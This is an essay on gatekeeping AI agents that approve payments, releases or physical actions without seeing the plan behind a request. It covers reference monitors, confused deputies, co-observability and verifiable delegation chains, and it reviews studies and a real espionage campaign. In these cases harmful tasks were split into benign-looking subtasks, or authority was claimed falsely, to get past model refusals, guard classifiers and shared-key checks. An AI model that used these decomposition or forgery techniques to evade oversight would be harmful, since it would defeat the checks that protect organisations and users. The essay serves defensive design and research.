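# Gatekeeping AI agents that see one request but not the plan behind it

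## What a gatekeeping agent does and what it sees

A gatekeeping agent, or gate, is an AI agent that must approve a payment, a software release or a physical action before it can take place. The agents around it are programs built on language models that can plan work, call other software and hand tasks to one another. Typically, one agent plans, several others carry out pieces of the plan, and the gate controls access to the bank account, the production servers or the machine. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the gate's position the execution boundary, the last point at which a system can deny a proposed action before it has an outside effect.

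Rule-checkers with no AI can guard the same place, and some gates combine fixed rules with a language model. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes one such gate for agents that write software. The gate intercepts each operation before the operating system executes it and applies fixed rules where they cover the case. Otherwise, a language model judges whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe.

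A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for five layers: the human user, the deploying company, the orchestrating agent, its sub-agents, and the tool that executes the operation. The narrower sense is more useful for a gatekeeping agent because it identifies the person or organisation that can answer for a request.

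A lax agent has a lower safety threshold than the gate, and carries out or forwards requests that the gate would question. Models differ a good deal in how lax they are. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 49 hazardous tasks to six models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 29 of them while GPT-5 refused 12. But the two look about equally lax if one counts only full compliance, with 11 tasks for GPT-5 and 10 for Claude, because GPT-5 mostly provided only part of what a task asked for.

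Context is whatever affects how harmful a request is but isn't in the request itself. It consists of where the request came from, what it is for, what other requests go with it, and the state of the world. Decomposition means splitting a task into parts that different agents or sessions handle separately, whether to hide the task's purpose or just to delegate the work.

### Three payments to a new supplier

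In a hypothetical case, a company's payment agent can approve single payments of up to $5,000, and company policy caps payments to a new supplier at $10,000 a week. One agent creates a record for a new supplier, and another agent, acting for a different principal, matches invoices to that record. Within the same week, the payment agent receives three requests, each for $4,900 to the same account.

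Every request is $100 under the limit, so every request passes. The first two payments total $9,800, which is within policy. The third brings the total to $14,700, which is $4,700 over the weekly cap, although the third request looked just like the first. The payments exceed the cap whether or not the invoices were fraudulent.

The obvious fix is for the agent to remember earlier requests. A payment agent that kept a weekly total for each account would have stopped the third payment, because all three requests reached the same agent and carried the same account number. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on a single call from checks that keep a history and relate calls to one another. It says the second kind can enforce a rule across calls only when the monitor observes those calls.

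### What a request contains

As Wu and colleagues describe it, an agent turns a person's words into a goal, the goal into a plan, the plan into calls to particular tools, and a call into one concrete operation with its values filled in. The gate decides at the execution boundary whether to allow that operation, which may differ materially from what the person asked for.

A request usually includes some identifying data along with the operation. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computing infrastructure, the gateway sends its decision engine the agent, the user, the tool, the tool's arguments and some attributes of the session. The arguments matter because a tool's name can sound harmless when the call is not. For example, a routine command that sets how many copies of a service should run will switch the service off if the number is zero.

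The core fields in the middle column below come from Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company and describe these gates in general terms. The omissions are inferred from those fields, and a particular system may supply some of the missing information.

| Gate | A request typically contains | It typically omits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The amount and the recipient, often with an invoice reference | Who set up the supplier and when, whether the goods arrived, other payments to the same account |
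| Software release | The software package and the environment it will run in | Why someone wants the change, who or what wrote it, how it will combine with other releases |
| Physical equipment | The command and the state the device should reach | Who is standing near the machine, what other machines have just done, what the movement is for |

Better forms would fill some of these gaps, but part of the problem is where the gate is placed. Surapani and colleagues compare six places at which a system can check an agent's action. A check close to the planning model has detailed information about the task but limited power to enforce its decision, since the agent may reach a tool another way. A check at the resource itself can enforce its decision firmly but has little information, often only who holds the credential. A payment gate makes the final decision because it is the last check before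 the money moves, and for the same reason it tends to have the least information about the purpose of the payment. AgentBouncer partly avoids this problem because its language model receives the task along with the operation. That is easier to arrange for one coding agent than for requests from several companies' agents.

### How one strict agent can protect the others

People often say that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. The economics of reliability has a more careful version. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, building on work by Jack Hirshleifer from 1983, distinguishes systems by how individual efforts combine. In a weakest-link system the lowest effort determines reliability, as with a city wall that attackers can cross at its lowest point. In a best-shot system, which one could also call a strongest-link system, only the highest effort counts, as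 when a city has several walls and the attackers must get over the tallest. (His remaining case adds the efforts together.)

Varian had programmers and system administrators in mind, and carrying the idea over to AI agents is an extrapolation. It goes like this. Give each agent *i* a strictness *s(i)*, and call any sequence of agents through which a harmful plan could reach its effect a route. If a route needs the consent of every agent on it, the strictest of them decides whether the plan gets through. Whoever is behind the plan can choose the easiest route. The protection *S* of the whole system is then

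*S* = the minimum, over all routes, of the maximum *s(i)* on that route.

If every route passes through a gate of strictness *s(g)*, each of those maxima is at least *s(g)*, and so is *S*, however lax the other agents are. Suppose the agent that creates supplier records has strictness 2, the agent that matches invoices has 3, and the payment agent has 9. As long as every payment needs the payment agent, the company's protection is 9. If the invoice agent is given a company card, it can pay without the payment agent, and the company's protection falls to 3.

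The essay *The Weakest Link Fallacy* argues that engineers overbuild secure systems, as they do planes and bridges, so that one failure does not bring the whole thing down. It concludes that the popular saying, that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, is plainly wrong. The argument is right about successive checks on one route, but the saying still holds where there is an unguarded route.

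An experiment with coding agents seems at first to count against strict gates altogether. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records in a store of files and asked agents questions that the files could answer. In the product Claude Code, a strong model that searched the files itself accepted one version of the forgery in 1 of 180 runs. When it had to send a cheaper model to search and report back, it accepted the forgery in 75 of 180. With a sub-agent as strong as itself the figure was 0. The strong model had the final word every time, and it failed anyway, because it was ruling on a report and not on the files. (The title overstates this result a little: the cheaper model alone fell for the forgery in 136 runs, so the strong one did stop something.)

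The formula therefore rests on an unstated assumption that the strictest agent can apply its standards to the plan. Testing agents one at a time will not show whether it can. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formally constructs two agents that are each safe on every input when run alone but unsafe as a pair. A strict gate protects unequal agents if every path to the action goes through it and it can recognise the harm in what reaches it.

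### No path around the gate

The first condition is an old one in computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different clearances. Its central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson requires the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to test completely.

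His reasoning on the middle requirement also applies here. If the system exempts some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. A finance assistant that can pay from a company card without asking the payment agent is in effect a second payment gate, probably a lax one that nobody has assessed as such.

A gate built on a language model has difficulty meeting the size requirement. Anderson faulted one commercial operating system of the time because its supervisor program, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to test completely, and a modern language model is far larger. A reasonable solution, though this is an inference from his principle, is to have a small conventional program enforce the model's decisions. This program holds the bank credentials and releases nothing without the gate's approval. Other agents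 then cannot bypass the model, though it may still judge badly.

The hard part is finding every path. Under the strict requirement in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, so developers must isolate the agent as well as build the gate. They can be wrong about whether they have done so. *Governed MCP* (2026), a preprint on controlling agents' tools from inside the operating system, withdraws an earlier claim that its system mediated all of 123 paths. A new count found 59 paths, of which the system mediated 43. This is one developer's count of their own system, and the unmediated paths may not all be dangerous. Wu and colleagues leave the matter outside their specification because whether every path crosses the boundary depends on the particular installation.

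### Recognising the harm

A gate that no request can bypass can still let harm through. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

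Nobody bypassed the check, but the request did not include whose authority was behind it. The compiler had both its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. His remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and did not have one.

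AI agents easily recreate the problem. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user allows an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential, so it makes the payment.

The supplier case is harder than Hardy's in one respect, because every agent that asked for $4,900 may have had full authority to ask. Proof of authority would have protected the billing file in Hardy's case, but here it would only confirm that three legitimate requesters each asked for a legitimate amount. The payment agent needs to see the other two requests and the age of the supplier record to recognise the breach, and it would also need to know the purpose to recognise a fraud.

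A stricter agent would still lack this information. The payment agent could refuse every request for $4,900 to a recently created account, which would prevent the breach but also leave honest new suppliers unpaid. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents' outgoing actions, explains that a monitor can often only approximate where a request came from and cannot specify intent in advance. If it must approve or refuse each request immediately, it will tend either to block legitimate work or to let attacks through.

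### Deliberate splitting and ordinary delegation

Someone with a harmful purpose can divide a task so that no single part reveals the purpose. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines this for groups of agents as a case where an orchestrating agent sends each part to a different sub-agent, and the harm can be inferred only from the sub-agents' combined records. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), real misuse spread over several contexts or accounts has featured prominently in recent threat disclosures, including reports by OpenAI and Anthropic.

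Ordinary delegation produces the same fragments even when nobody intends to hide anything. An orchestrating agent summarises the user's task and gives a sub-agent the part it needs, and the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, the subordinate agent received only the delegated instruction, not the original task. Routine splitting can itself make a model less cautious. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), attacks on one agent succeeded 79.1% of the time when it worked from an orchestrator's list of subtasks, compared with 27.9% when it worked from the user's own instruction.

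Wang and Mannby could check what was lost in the handover because their forged record lacked a provenance line that every genuine record had. The strong model pointed out the missing line in all 180 runs when it opened the file itself, but the cheaper model's report mentioned it in only 96 of 180. The strong model accepted the forgery in 54 of the 84 runs without this warning and in 21 of the 96 runs with it, so lost context cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and Mannby call the link between the missing warning and acceptance an association, because they did not control what the cheaper model included in its report.

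The two causes call for different responses from whoever runs the gate, even though the requests may be identical. If agents have merely dropped context, it can be restored by having agents earlier in the chain pass it along, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to set rules for how agents delegate and share context. Someone who split the task on purpose has a reason to break those rules or give a false account. The three payments of $4,900 could come from one person trying to stay under the $5,000 limit, or from three departments that unknowingly ordered from the same new supplier. If the payment agent asks what each payment is for, the departments will tell it, but the person may well have three plausible answers ready.

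## What a single request can and cannot reveal

Before giving a stronger model or better instructions to a gate that approved something it should have stopped, its designer should ask whether two situations could look identical to the gate but require opposite decisions. If they could, a better classifier of that request won't help, because the gate will make the same decision in both.

Leaving the decision to chance doesn't help either. A gate that randomly approves 90% of such requests lets through 90% of the harmful ones and blocks 10% of the legitimate ones. Lowering the approval rate to 40% lets through 40% of the harmful ones and blocks 60% of the legitimate ones. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so the designer can reduce one only by increasing the other.

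The payment agent in the supplier case fails this test twice. Without a weekly total, it cannot distinguish the first payment of $4,900, which it should approve, from the third, which it should stop. Even with the total, it cannot distinguish a first payment for goods that arrived from a first payment on a forged invoice, because the total is $4,900 in both cases. The designer therefore has to repeat the test whenever the gate gains new information, to find the situations that still look identical and identify what is missing.

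### The same test in control theory

Control theorists worked out an exact version of this test for discrete-event systems, which are processes described as sequences of events, such as a part arriving or a valve opening. A supervisor sees only some of these events and can forbid only some of them. Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988) determined in abstract terms when a supervisor can do its job within both limits.

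Because the supervisor cannot see every event, the rules it enforces must meet a condition called observability. Two permitted histories, *s* and *t*, look the same to the supervisor if they differ only in events it cannot see. If the supervisor can forbid an event *e* that could follow either history, the rules must allow *e* after both or forbid it after both.

Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, studied systems in which several supervisors, each with a partial view, must together enforce rules for the whole system. Rudie and Willems (1993), in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, set out the resulting condition, co-observability. In their model, one supervisor's veto is enough to block an event. Whenever the rules forbid an event, at least one supervisor with a veto over it must be able to tell from its own view that the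 event is forbidden. If only one supervisor has a veto over the event, its view must be enough. Supervisors that permit exactly the legal behaviour exist only if co-observability holds and events that nobody can prevent never break the rules.

In the supplier case, only the payment agent can stop the money, so it must be able to decide from what it sees. The agent that created the supplier record may know that it did so yesterday, and on whose orders, but this information can't help stop a bad payment unless it reaches the payment agent. Komenda and Masopust point out in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* that some control problems have no solution unless the supervisors communicate.

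The theory assumes that someone has described every possible sequence of events and marked the legal ones. Rudie and Willems prove that a computer can then check co-observability in reasonable time, at least for systems with a finite number of states. No company could write such a description for all its payments, so the theorem applies to AI agents only by analogy. The simple test doesn't need one, because a single pair of look-alike situations is enough to fail it.

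A gate could avoid approving any harmful plan by refusing everything. Rudie and Willems rule this out in their more general problem, where the designer specifies the minimum behaviour that the supervisors must allow as well as the maximum. Someone who runs a payment gate likewise needs to decide which payments must always go through as well as which must never go through.

### How far one request can move the odds

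Real requests are rarely identical to the last character. They differ in wording, timing and amount, and some of these differences may be slightly more common in harmful plans. Bayes' rule gives the value of such a clue:

odds of harm after seeing the request = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a given request in a harmful plan divided by the probability of seeing it in a benign one. If, for illustration, 1 request in 10,000 belongs to a harmful plan, the odds before the gate looks at the request are 1 to 9,999.

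If the request is equally common in harmful and benign plans, the ratio is 1 and the probability of harm stays at 0.01%. This happens when there are many matched benign requests, meaning legitimate requests for the same thing the harmful plan needs. Examining such a request for longer does not help the gate tell which kind of plan it belongs to.

A ratio of 20 raises the probability that a request is harmful to only about 0.2%. A million real requests would contain only 100 harmful ones. If the clue appears in 80% of the harmful requests and 4% of the legitimate ones, a gate that acts on it stops 80 harmful requests and blocks 39,996 legitimate ones, or about 500 for every harmful one it stops. Its false denial rate, the share of legitimate requests that it blocks, is still only 4%. The same clue would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests, where 95%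 of the requests with the clue would be harmful.

If a contextual fact were true of half the harmful requests and 1 in 10,000 of the legitimate ones, a ratio of 5,000, it would raise the probability that a request is harmful to about 33%. Refusing every request it applies to would stop 50 harmful requests in the million and block about 100 legitimate ones. Whether a one-in-three chance justifies refusal depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, but a person could at least review the 150 cases.

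The wording of a request will seldom provide a ratio of 5,000. A fact from elsewhere might, for example that the supplier's bank account belongs to the employee who created the supplier record. There is also a difference in who controls the evidence. Someone who writes the request can copy an ordinary one and push the ratio of its wording towards 1, but will usually find it harder to change who owns a bank account. (This last point is an inference about incentives, and a determined fraudster can of course open an account in another name.)

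### Harm in the request, in the total or in the purpose

How much a gate can do alone depends on where the evidence of harm is. The table sorts invented examples for the three types of gate.

| Gate | Visible in one request | Visible only in a total or sequence | Depends on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The recipient is on a sanctions list | Several payments exceed a weekly cap | A consultant's fee pays for real work, or the same fee is a bribe |
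| Software release | The package contains known malware | One release connects a database to a service, and another opens that service to the internet | A remote-access tool is for technical support, or for spying |
| Physical equipment | The command exceeds the machine's speed limit | Two valves are open at once, though either alone is safe | Someone cuts the power for a repair, or for a burglary |

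Better classifiers help with the cases in the left-hand column, where a gate can be wrong because it makes careless mistakes or lacks information. A gate without the sanctions list will miss the first example, but supplying the list fixes this.

The entries in the middle column require information about other requests or the state those requests have left behind. Sometimes this is easy to supply, as with the weekly total for each account. It is harder when the requests reach different gates or come from apparently unrelated parties. When nothing links the requests, there is a formal limit on what any gate can do.

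For cases in the right-hand column, even a complete record of requests may not be enough to judge a request. Two companies could pay the same consultant the same fee on the same day, and one of the payments could be a bribe. The gate needs evidence about what the money is for, and the people who know may have a reason to lie.

### Harmless help from a capable model

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early statement of the problem for language models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They observed that many malicious tasks have a hard part that is benign and an easy part that is malicious. An adversary can give the hard part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and the easy part to a weak model that doesn't. They credit Glukhov and colleagues (2023) with the argument that no refusal mechanism can guarantee safety, because a single model may solve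 all the harmless parts of a harmful task.

Jones and colleagues tried to get models to write working programs with deliberate security flaws, using 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. A strong model received only the question, and a weak model then edited its answer to add the flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases. Claude alone never succeeded, because it refused. Llama alone succeeded in 2% of cases with a single prompt and in 3% when it did both steps.

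The gain was smaller with some other models. Mistral 7B, a small model with weaker safeguards, reached 24% alone and 50% with Claude's help. The questions were synthetic and GPT-4 graded the answers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

In this experiment, Claude received a programming question that an honest developer could have asked word for word, so no amount of extra caution about the question would have revealed the plan. A gate for software releases is better placed than Claude was because the finished program, including its flaw, has to pass through it. The gate may still miss the flaw, but a better reviewer could find it.

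### Whole tasks and divided tasks

Jones and colleagues tested models that produce text and images, while *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents that use software. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. The tasks are based on 101 outlines that the researchers wrote by hand, covering eight types of harm such as data theft, invoice tampering and falsified audit records. A language model divided each task into 3 to 9 subtasks, six on average.

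Each agent received each task both as a single instruction and as a series of subtasks sent one at a time. After each subtask, the researchers erased the conversation, as though the next one came from a different account. Only changes to files and databases carried over.

| Agent | Refused the whole task | Refused at least one subtask | Completed the harm when divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 43% |
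| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 68% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 32% |

These refusal rates for divided tasks are a lenient measure, since refusing one of about six subtasks was enough to count. When an agent failed to complete a divided task, it was usually because it made a mistake operating the software. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of the failures, depending on the agent. The newest models in the table refused more often than smaller models in the same families, but still refused fewer than one divided task in five.

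The researchers also checked whether each subtask looked benign on its own. They showed all 1,522 subtasks to three guard models, which are small models that label text as safe or harmful, and withheld the rest of the task. The guards labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks as benign. Each guard therefore flagged at most 53 subtasks, which came from no more than about a fifth of the 253 tasks. One person also labelled a sample of 150 subtasks, and these labels matched the guards' on 95% to 99% of them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were so few harmful labels that a guard that called everything benign would have scored almost as well.

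Passing a guard model is also much easier than being indistinguishable from honest work. Kothamasu and colleagues did not include matched benign requests, so their results do not show how often an honest employee would ask for the same thing, or how much legitimate work a more suspicious agent would refuse. An agent that refused every subtask would get a perfect score on this benchmark but be useless at work.

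Another reason for caution in applying the results to gates is that some subtasks looked harmless because the instruction referred to details stored elsewhere. Kothamasu and colleagues note that a safety filter readily refuses an instruction that contains both the action and the harmful value. A gate at the execution boundary should receive the operation with its values filled in, so it may recognise harm that was missing from the instruction. This is an inference, because the study tested agents that carry out instructions, not a separate gate. It suggests the simple precaution of making sure the gate judges the actual operation rather than a reference to a file it hasn't opened.

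A language model screened the scenarios for plausibility, and the researchers then checked every task by hand. Audit tampering and financial crime make up 47% of the set, and Kothamasu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture how real attackers behave or what constrains them. The benchmark could overstate how well these attacks work, because a real company has payment limits and suspicious colleagues that the simulation may lack. It could also understate it, because a skilled person might divide a task better than the fixed procedure did. The results are good evidence that agents which recognise a harmful task often fail to recognise its parts, but they don't show how often such attacks would succeed against a company.

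### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

A plan can become harmful without anyone dividing it on purpose. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary-sounding office requests that lead an orchestrating agent to plan something that breaks company policy. In one example, an employee asks for a live dashboard of customer accounts that board members can open on their own devices. The orchestrator plans to extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service. Each step is routine, but together they send personal data outside the company without the data protection agreement that company policy requires.

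Ahad and colleagues tested 14 such requests and counted 10 (71%) as successful attacks. Neither of the two safety classifiers used as the official filter flagged any of the 42 subtasks. The researchers also claim to prove that no upgrade to a classifier of single subtasks could close this gap.

The proof starts from a fragmentation score, which is 1 minus the highest harm score that any classifier gives to any subtask. A score of 1 means that every classifier gave every subtask a harm score of 0. The first theorem is that a plan evades every classifier with threshold *τ* exactly when its fragmentation score is above 1 − *τ*, which is the definition rearranged. The second theorem is that if a plan has a score of 1 and a separate judge of whole plans rates it unsafe, then every step looks safe while the whole is unsafe. This also follows directly from the definition.

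These results don't show that a better classifier would fail. The fragmentation score depends on the classifiers used, and a new one could give a subtask a higher harm score, which would lower the plan's fragmentation score. To rule out every better classifier, Ahad and colleagues would have to show that each of the same subtasks also occurs in a plan that complies with policy, which is the test given at the start of this section. Their benign comparisons don't meet it, because they used summary figures and internal channels where the attacks used individual records and outside channels. A classifier that knew the company's policy might notice such differences in a single step.

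Their own diagnostics suggest that the steps did carry some signal. In 12 of the 14 cases, a language model that scored policy violations from 1 to 5 gave a single subtask a 4, the score a whole plan needed to count as an attack. A second analysis, in which a model reasoned through each plan in stages, found a violation in a single step in all 14. These judges may have been too suspicious, since the policy scorer also objected to 36% of the compliant rewrites of the requests. Another classifier, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42 attack subtasks and 7 of 24 benign ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Whether the steps seem to carry real signal therefore depends on the judge, and a theorem cannot settle the question.

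A language model that judged whole plans, and had to cite the policy clause a plan violated, flagged 10 of the 14 attack plans and none of 8 benign plans. Ahad and colleagues report in their abstract that this judge and a set of data-flow rules together detected every confirmed attack. But a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the judge had flagged it, so the judge could not have missed one. The judge returned an uncertain verdict on the other four attack plans, although their requests had also passed the researchers' check for real harm. If those four were harmful, the judge caught 10 of 14 attacks, not all of them.

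The data-flow rules offer a fairer comparison because they played no part in the definition. They check, for example, whether a plan sends sensitive data outside the company or collects more than the task needs. They flagged 12 of the 14 attack plans and none of the 8 benign ones. That is encouraging, but with only eight benign plans, the true false denial rate could be as high as about 31% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). At that rate, the likelihood ratio would be around 3, which is nearly useless if harmful plans are rare. The experiments also used prompted models to imitate the agents, and Ahad and colleagues leave tests on working agent systems to future work.

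In the dashboard example, even a gate that understood the plan perfectly might not be able to tell whether it complies with policy. The same three steps would comply if the company had signed the data protection agreement, and the plan may not include that information. The gate must therefore check whether the agreement was signed.

### When division suppresses a model's own caution

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* examines a different failure, in which the model proceeds despite available evidence of danger. Its benchmark has 300 tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Every instruction is benign, but the task leads to something harmful, such as a fake login page or a document with passwords that the agent is about to send to an outsider. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone. The figure was 92.7%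 when GPT-5 planned the work and Sonnet only clicked and typed.

To find out why, the researchers chose 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when it worked alone but never refused when GPT-5 did the planning. They then gave Sonnet the planner's complete list of subtasks in place of the user's instruction, which produced the rise from 27.9% to 79.1% described earlier. The effect would probably be smaller on a random selection of tasks, because these were chosen for the sharp difference between the two setups.

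Sonnet saw the complete list, with no companion request hidden from it, yet it was far less cautious than when it read the user's own words. The researchers then asked the model to use the list and the opening screen to infer what the user wanted, and to write that as one instruction. With that instruction, the attacks succeeded on 86.1% of the tasks. This suggests that, for a gate, a list of steps may be a poor substitute for the user's original statement of what they wanted done.

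Subtask size also affected how often the planner refused. It refused 5 of 80 tasks when it had to hand over the work two actions at a time, and 15 when it had to describe the whole job in one subtask. The model that did the clicking and typing refused only one or two in every condition. According to the researchers, a broad instruction forces the planner to spell out the risky workflow, while an instruction to type a username contains nothing the planner would object to.

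Better judgement can help here, unlike with the programming questions in the Jones experiment, because the suspicious email or web page was visible. Claude 4.5 Opus, a stronger model, caused harm on 48.0% of the 300 tasks when it worked alone, compared with Sonnet's 73.0%. A designer who finds a gate approving harmful requests should therefore check whether the gate already had the evidence before concluding that it needs more context.

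### A real campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers' software split the work into technical tasks for Claude sub-agents, such as scanning for weaknesses and checking credentials. According to Anthropic, each task appeared legitimate on its own. The company estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

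This account comes from Anthropic, which could see only the activity that went through Claude. It does establish that attackers split their plans into separate requests in practice, and the pattern seems to have continued. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations in the company's latest threat report.

The campaign is weaker evidence that splitting an attack into small tasks is enough to defeat a careful model, because Anthropic describes role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part at all. The operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be doing defensive testing. Scanning a network for weaknesses is ordinary work when its owner has ordered it, so Claude's decision depended on a claim about who was asking. At their peak the attackers sent thousands of requests, several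 per second, and Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. A single task would not have shown that pattern, which is the reason for monitors that compare several records.

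## Checking where a request came from

The operators in Anthropic's account got Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms. A gate can test such a claim only if the request comes with evidence that the requester couldn't simply make up. Provenance is a verifiable record of where a request or file came from and who handled it. For a request, the core of this record is the delegation chain, which lists in order the agents from the original principal to the requester and the authority passed at each step.

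To rely on a delegation chain, a gate has to identify the principal at the start of the chain, verify every signature, and confirm that authority only narrows with each delegation. It also has to check that the chain belongs to this request and hasn't already been used, and that the files behind the request have a known origin.

### The transitive delegation problem

Suppose a manager asks an assistant agent to settle the month's invoices. The assistant gives part of the job to a finance agent, which asks a payment agent to send $4,900. The payment agent can confirm the finance agent's identity, but this doesn't establish that the manager wanted the payment. Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem. Context gets lost at each handover, so the final action can have a valid credential without a clear connection to what the person authorised.

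*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) says that a solution must prevent agents from gaining authority by passing it along, and must let someone withdraw that authority at any point in the chain. The final action must require the original principal's permission, but that permission must not be enough on its own, so that other rules can still apply, such as a weekly cap on payments to new suppliers. According to the paper, no widely deployed system fully achieves this for agents that delegate to one another, although research prototypes handle parts of the problem.

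The gate needs records of both who passed authority to whom and where information came from. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two. For example, the manager may be entitled to order a payment even though the account number came from a stranger's email.

### Finding the principal

Many web services already use OAuth, a standard that lets one service act for a user on another. The service presents a token, a small data file that identifies the user. An extension called token exchange lets the token list earlier agents too. For example, a token could show that agent B is acting for Alice and that agent A handled the task before B.

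*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the list of earlier agents is for information only and that the standard doesn't define how to validate the path. The standard also doesn't require a signature on each step, according to *chain splicing writeup*. A payment agent could therefore receive a token that names Alice and agent A without any proof that agent A ever handled the task. Prasad and colleagues propose six formats for chains that a recipient can verify, but their proposal is still a draft.

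### Signatures and shared keys

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer applies a private key to a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If someone changes even one character of the message, the check fails. The gate also needs a reliable list of which public key belongs to whom, because an attacker who can add an entry to the list can produce signatures that the gate will accept.

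A simpler method is to give all the agents the same secret key, which they use to compute a code for each message. But any agent that can check a code can also create one. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) demonstrated the consequence with Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents from different developers use to exchange messages and tasks.

One experiment used a medical reimbursement process with synthetic data and four parties: a client, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent that makes the final decision. The patient's agent created an authorisation for up to €120 and protected it with a code computed from a shared key. In one test, the hospital's agent raised the limit to €9,000, computed a new code with the same shared key and signed its own request with its own private key. The insurer's agent accepted the request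 because every check passed.

No one had to steal a key or break any cryptography, because the code proved only that someone with the shared key had written the authorisation, not that its terms were unchanged. One of the remedies Donno and colleagues suggest is to keep the originator's own signature on the authorisation all the way down the chain. The hospital's agent could then still ask for €9,000, but it couldn't produce the patient's signature on that amount.

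### The verified execution trace

A hash chain prevents someone from removing or reordering steps unnoticed, which separate signatures don't do. A hash is a short fingerprint of a message, computed so that nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same one. Each signed message in the chain includes the hash of the message before it, so a changed message no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

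In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) use a hash chain to build what they call a verified execution trace. They consider a group of agents with separate operators and no central coordinator. Each agent does the part of the task it can and passes the rest to another. Every message in the trace has ten fields.

| Field | What it contains | What the recipient can check |
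|---|---|---|
| Task identifier | A unique label for the user's task | It is the same in every message |
| Timestamp | When the sender wrote the message | The steps are in a plausible order |
| Step number | The message's position in the trace | No step is missing |
| Deadline | The user's time limit | It has not passed, and nobody has changed it |
| Sender | The user or agent handing over the task | The signature matches this sender |
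| Recipient | The agent or user who should receive it | The message reached the right place |
| Completed work | The result of this step | Nobody has altered it since, though it may be wrong |
| Remaining work | The task the sender passes on | Nobody has altered it since, though it may depart from the original task |
| Allowed agents | The user's list of agents that may take part | Sender and recipient are both on it, and nobody has changed it |
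| Previous hash | The fingerprint of the message before | The link to that message is intact |

The sender signs a hash of all ten fields, adds the signed message to the trace and forwards the whole trace. In the user's first message, the remaining work is the complete task, and there is no previous hash. A recipient can verify either the latest message or the entire trace. Laws and colleagues recommend verifying the entire trace, because the extra computation takes negligible time compared with running a language model.

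A gate at the end of such a trace could read the user's signed task in its original wording, followed by each agent's account of what it did. This use is an inference, because the system was not designed for gates. The user can restrict which agents take part and set a deadline, but there is no separate field for permissions such as a spending limit.

The security analysis assumes that users are honest and that malicious agents do not collude. This is reasonable for protecting a user from one bad agent, but a gate facing a deliberately divided plan can't rely on either assumption, because the user may have the harmful purpose and several agents may work for the same person. If three agents in a row collude, they can rewrite the steps between them and sign the new versions before passing the trace on, and every hash will match. This last point is also an inference, but it follows from how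 the chain works, since the only signatures in that stretch belong to the colluding agents.

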